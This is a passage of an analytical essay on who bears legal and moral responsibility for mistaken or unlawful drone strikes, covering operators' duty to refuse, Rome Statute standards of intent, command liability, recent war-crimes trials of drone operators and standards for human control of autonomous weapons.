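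Members of an FPV team have fewer people to blame for a mistake, but also fewer to catch it. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a legal researcher, told Swissinfo that "the person remotely controlling the drone and taking the decision to target" must make sure that an attack is lawful. An FPV pilot who picks his own targets does both. In the Reaper strike, the pilot controls the aircraft and the commander decides on the attack, and each may assume that the other has checked whether it is lawful.

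### Can an operator refuse?

Soldiers have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that any reasonable person would see is criminal. The standard example is an order to kill a prisoner. BBC's *Russian soldier sentenced to life in jail in unprecedented Ukrainian trial* reports the conviction of Dmitry Kurashov for shooting a Ukrainian who had surrendered, though police said he had acted on orders. Hromadske's *Russian marine gets life sentence for executing Ukrainian POWs in Kursk Oblast* describes a similar verdict on a marine who understood that his order was criminal and could have refused it.

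Both men could see that their victims were prisoners. A remote operator is more likely to hear "strike the white car" than "kill the aid worker". An order to strike a car is not manifestly unlawful, because whether the strike is wrong depends on who is inside. The duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders therefore covers few mistaken strikes, and the authority to stop when unsure is more useful to operators.

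Crews of large aircraft seem to have this power. Lieutenant Clifton and Captain Andy both delayed a strike by raising a doubt with a controller. Public accounts of an operator refusing a confirmed order are much harder to find. Such refusals may be rare, or armed forces may keep them quiet. Some may also look like accidents. Jamming brings down so many FPV drones that a pilot who didn't want to kill someone could miss on purpose and blame the jamming.

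Geneva Call's booklet for Ukrainian operators requires them to suspend an attack if there is doubt about whether the target is military, until someone has verified it. Its checklist gives the operator the "final decision on engagement", but begins by forbidding a launch until the team has confirmed every point "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". Read literally, this lets a commander order a launch with some points unconfirmed, perhaps including the one about the operator's final decision.

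Once the drone is in the air, the checklist has no such exception. Any doubt about the target or the presence of civilians means suspending or cancelling the attack. An FPV pilot can seldom suspend an attack and usually has to cancel it, which will probably mean losing the drone. A unit that wants its pilots to follow the rule therefore has to accept those losses without complaint.

### Moral courage from a safe office

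Refusing can take courage even when the operator is physically safe. The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick argued that drone operators risk their reputations, careers and mental health, and need moral courage to do what is right. In a reply, *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, Sparrow (2015) accepted much of his point about moral courage, but still thought that operators in complete safety had little need for physical courage.

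Kirkpatrick thought that obeying an order to kill also takes moral courage, and cited operators' trauma as evidence. Sparrow replied that trauma does not prove operators were reluctant when they killed, and that remembering having felt nothing may even contribute to the trauma. He found published accounts of operators who killed reluctantly and of others who were eager to attack, and concluded only that some operators show moral courage when they kill.

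The case that refusing takes courage is stronger. Armed forces prize discipline and loyalty, and drone crews often form close communities. An operator who refuses may lose friends and a career, while one who obeys usually loses nothing right away.

Sparrow also gave reasons to think that remote operators need less of this courage than soldiers on the ground. They may feel less terror and anger, and they probably feel less pressure from loyalty than marines in a squad do. And because the aircraft's data is recorded, commanders are likely to be careful about what they order.

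That last reason holds only if a commander expects someone who disapproves to see the record. Around Kherson, footage of attacks on civilians appeared on Telegram, so recording the attacks evidently did not prevent them.

Live video also lets superiors watch while an operator is deciding. AFP's *Art, maths and killing* (2026) describes how Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, oversees attacks from an underground post with walls of screens and scoreboards of destroyed targets. A pilot who is being watched may find it harder to turn away from a doubtful target, or may be less tempted to take an unlawful shot. Much probably depends on how superiors have treated pilots who turned away.

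### When is a mistaken strike a crime?

The ICRC regards armed drones as legally comparable to weapons launched from crewed aircraft, so the ordinary law of war crimes applies. The main text of that law is the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

To convict an operator under the statute of attacking a civilian, prosecutors have to prove that the operator meant to attack that person and knew the person was a civilian. For a disproportionate attack, they have to prove the operator knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the operator lacked this intent or knowledge, and the statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

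This has the uncomfortable result that an operator can be gravely to blame without being a war criminal. Of the three operators who might have killed the farmer at the drain, the misled one is innocent, as most people would expect. But the careless one, who couldn't be bothered to zoom in, is probably innocent of this war crime too, because he honestly took the farmer for a fighter. He may still face other charges, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, and national law may punish negligence.

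An operator who fired on orders has a narrow defence under Article 33 of the statute. It applies only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Judges do not have to believe a pilot who claims to have made a mistake. In a legal analysis of the attack on the Kherson vegetable seller, Krikunenko explains that a camera can help to prove what the operator knew, though it does not make the crime more serious. If a drone repeatedly changes direction to follow one man, with no obvious military target in view, a mistake becomes hard to believe. Footage from other cameras can also help. On 6 August 2026, a surveillance camera in Sumy recorded an FPV drone pursuing and striking a person in the street. Such footage can show what was nearby, but not how clear the pilot's own picture was.

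A commander can be guilty in more ways than an operator can:

- A commander who orders a crime is liable for it, under Article 25.
- A commander who lies to an operator about who the target is can be guilty of committing the crime "through another person", even though the operator is innocent.
- Under Article 28, a commander who gave no order can be liable for crimes by subordinates under his or her effective control. Prosecutors must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or to report them.

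"Should have known" is a lower standard than the one for operators, so a commander can be convicted for carelessness. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If everyone involved in a strike made an honest but careless mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The strike on the house could go wrong this way if each of the four people was a little too sure of their own part.

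The analyst and the lawyer could be liable if they knowingly helped with a crime, and Geneva Call says that people who fail to report one could be too. Designers are harder to hold liable, because an engineer who built a confusing display seldom intended to harm a particular civilian, and the booklet acknowledges that existing treaties do not explicitly divide responsibility among operators, commanders and manufacturers. The state remains responsible for its forces' violations in any case, though it cannot be imprisoned.

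A false report from a superior does not always protect a soldier much in practice. *Ukraine Jails Russian Soldier For 10 Years For Shelling Residential Building* describes the 2022 case of Mikhail Kulikov, a sergeant who fired a tank's cannon at a block of flats. He said his superior had shouted that someone with a grenade launcher was inside, which was false. Nobody was hurt, but Kulikov was sentenced to ten years in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a drone operator who insisted he had believed such a report.

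### What courts have done with drone operators

IWPR's *Ukraine: “Any Male is a Target”* describes the first conviction of a Russian drone operator in the Kherson region, which came in June 2025. On 12 May 2023, a married couple walking through the village of Odradokamianka heard a drone and hid in some bushes. The husband, Serhii, thought it had gone and stepped back onto the road, where a grenade fell beside him and badly injured his leg, chest and hand. A court sentenced Stepan Suminin, a 22-year-old corporal in Russian military intelligence, *in absentia* to 12 years.

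Prosecutors could not tell from the couple's testimony and fragments of the grenade who had flown the drone or what he had been thinking. Suminin himself provided that evidence in his exchange with his brother. He sent his brother a photograph of the drone with its munitions, described how it had wounded people, and forwarded a Ukrainian official's post about the casualty. When his brother asked whether he had dropped munitions on civilians, Suminin answered that it made no difference to him and that "any male person is a target".

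Suminin has no hope of arguing that he mistook Serhii for a soldier, because he made no such claim in his messages. The messages also show that he had not acted alone, since he said that "colleagues" had guided him to the target. He confessed to his commander as well as to his brother. IWPR mentions no charges against any of these people.

Few operators leave such evidence. A Kherson prosecutor said that his region had opened 3,339 cases about drone attacks by September 2025, and that only Suminin's had ended in a conviction. Operators can be 5 to 15 kilometres from the people they hit, behind a front line that investigators cannot cross.

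Ukraine has since brought a larger case against ten drone operators from Russia's 404th regiment, whom the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) named as war-crimes suspects in June 2026. They allegedly tracked people through the streets of Kherson, bombed ambulances in a hospital's grounds and attacked rescuers responding to shelling. *Investigation completed into 10 Russian military personnel involved in drone attacks*, from Censor.NET, reports that prosecutors sent the indictment to court that September. One operator allegedly attacked rescue workers twice, which would be hard to explain as a misreading of the screen.

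Russia has also convicted Ukrainian operators, according to the state outlet RT, which relies on Russia's Investigative Committee.

| Accused | Charge | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Suminin, Russian operator | War crime against two civilians | 12 years *in absentia*, June 2025 |
| Ten operators of Russia's 404th regiment | War crimes in Kherson during 2025 | Indictment in court, September 2026 |
| Zenich, Ukrainian operator | Killing a civilian in the Bryansk region | Life *in absentia*, June 2026 |
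| Bondarovich, commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment | Organising and directing a terrorist act | Life *in absentia*, July 2026 |
| Dimukov, Ukrainian operator | Terrorist act that caused a death | Life *in absentia*, October 2026 |
| Tretyakov, Ukrainian operator | Terrorist act in the Bryansk region | Life *in absentia*, November 2026 |

The terrorism charges matter because soldiers who obey the law of war are not supposed to be tried merely for fighting. Prosecutors in a war-crimes case have to show that the target was unlawful, but a court may be able to convict someone of terrorism without deciding that. RT's reports of the sentences given to Dimukov, Tretyakov and Bondarovich are therefore weak evidence that the men committed war crimes, though they do not show that the men were innocent.

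A Russian court also sentenced Brovdi to life in prison *in absentia* in March 2026 over a roadside explosion that killed a Russian television journalist, Daily News Hungary reports. His defence objected that nobody had proved his direct involvement. Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be responsible without being directly involved, but prosecutors would have to prove that the attack was a crime and that he either ordered it or knew about it and failed to act.

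No drone operator attended any of these trials, so none of the accused could explain what he had seen, or what he had been told and by whom. Their absence was typical, since only 22 of the 242 Russians whom Ukrainian courts had convicted of war crimes by March 2026 were convicted in person, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine registered nearly 69,000 new Russian war crimes over the past year* (2026). In the year from June 2025, prosecutors registered about 68,900 war crimes and courts returned 97 guilty verdicts.

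### Operator, command or both?

People who put most of the blame on the operator can point out that the operator carries out the order, has the last chance to stop, and often has the best view. This argument is persuasive about Suminin, who could see a man in the road and didn't care who he was. It is less persuasive about the crew that attacked the house, because they couldn't check the intelligence used to select their target.

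The case for holding commanders responsible is that they decide beforehand how many targets to strike in a day, how much doubt is acceptable and what happens to a pilot who turns back. They also see patterns that one pilot cannot. Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, took this view when he called the FPV attacks on civilians a method of terror and not one operator's isolated cruelty (*Russia turns FPV drones into tools of terror against civilians*). Yet all ten people in the Kherson indictment are operators. Ukraine does charge commanders when it can identify their orders. *The case of three Russian commanders* (Office of the Prosecutor General, 2025) concerns a brigade commander and two subordinates accused over 20 deaths in the city of Chernihiv, though these were not from a drone attack.

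However, if the command is chiefly to blame, it is hard to know where the blame should stop, because the brigade commander also had orders. Blaming the command would also excuse a pilot who enjoyed the work as much as one who dreaded it.

The philosopher Seumas Miller defends a third answer, joint responsibility. On his account, people act jointly when each does a part to bring about an end they share, such as destroying a target. Each is responsible for his or her own part and, together with the others, for the result. For Miller, joint responsibility always belongs to individuals, because he does not think an army is a moral agent that could take the blame off its members.

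This answer suits a strike better than the other two because it doesn't force a choice between the person who fired and the person who gave the order. Suminin would be responsible for wounding Serhii, and so would the colleagues who guided him there, if they knew or didn't care that Serhii was a civilian. Their responsibility would not reduce his. The answer also gives a sensible result for the designer of a bad display, who is to blame for poor work but never shared the aim of killing this particular man.

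A practical weakness of joint responsibility is that an institution can easily say "we are all responsible" to avoid naming anyone. In the strike on the house, where four people were each 90% sure, each person's share of the blame might look too small to act on. Miller's view is useful only if investigators also establish what each person did and ask who set up a process in which nobody had to consider the decision as a whole. That person may have had no part in the strike itself.

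### The operator as scapegoat

An operator is convenient to blame because the shot is on a time-stamped recording, while the meeting at which a general decided to double the number of strikes probably isn't. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame and the rest of the system is left unharmed.

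The danger is greater when the operator has less control. An operator who has two minutes to approve a target proposed by software, and no way to question the intelligence, may be there mostly so that someone can be held responsible. Just Security warns that greater autonomy in drones could make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and having a person nominally make the decision is a tempting way around that problem.

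To judge whether an operator is to blame or is a scapegoat, investigators can ask what a competent, conscientious operator would have done with the same information, orders and time. If that operator would also have fired, punishing the real one will not prevent the next mistake, and investigators should look further up the chain of command. The imagined operator has to be conscientious as well as typical, because if investigators asked only what most pilots in the unit would have done, each of the men who hunted civilians in Kherson could cite the others' conduct as an excuse.

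Operators can also exaggerate their own helplessness. A pilot who never asked a question cannot fairly complain that nobody told him anything, and a careless operator who didn't zoom in cannot fairly blame the camera. A written record of doubts would help honest operators, since it could show that they raised a concern and a superior overruled them.

### What official standards require

Most official standards for the human who approves force come from debates about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on these weapons requires systems that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy from 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases leave much to the judgment of whoever decides what is appropriate. A Reaper or an ordinary FPV drone would easily meet both standards because a person fires the missile or flies the drone,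 even if that person knows very little about the target.

No treaty in force sets a more exact standard, though states have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 13 November, the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. It has argued since 2021 for binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

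Geneva Call's booklet, which is guidance and not law, is more specific. It calls for meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. It also recommends that an autonomous system that loses its link return to base, shut down or disable itself.

FPV drones with automatic final guidance do the reverse by design. These drones may fall outside that recommendation, because a pilot chose the target and the booklet defines autonomous systems as those that can choose for themselves. But the general checklist also requires teams to activate an emergency stop before launch, and a stop that works only while the link is working cannot help a pilot who notices a child after the link is lost.
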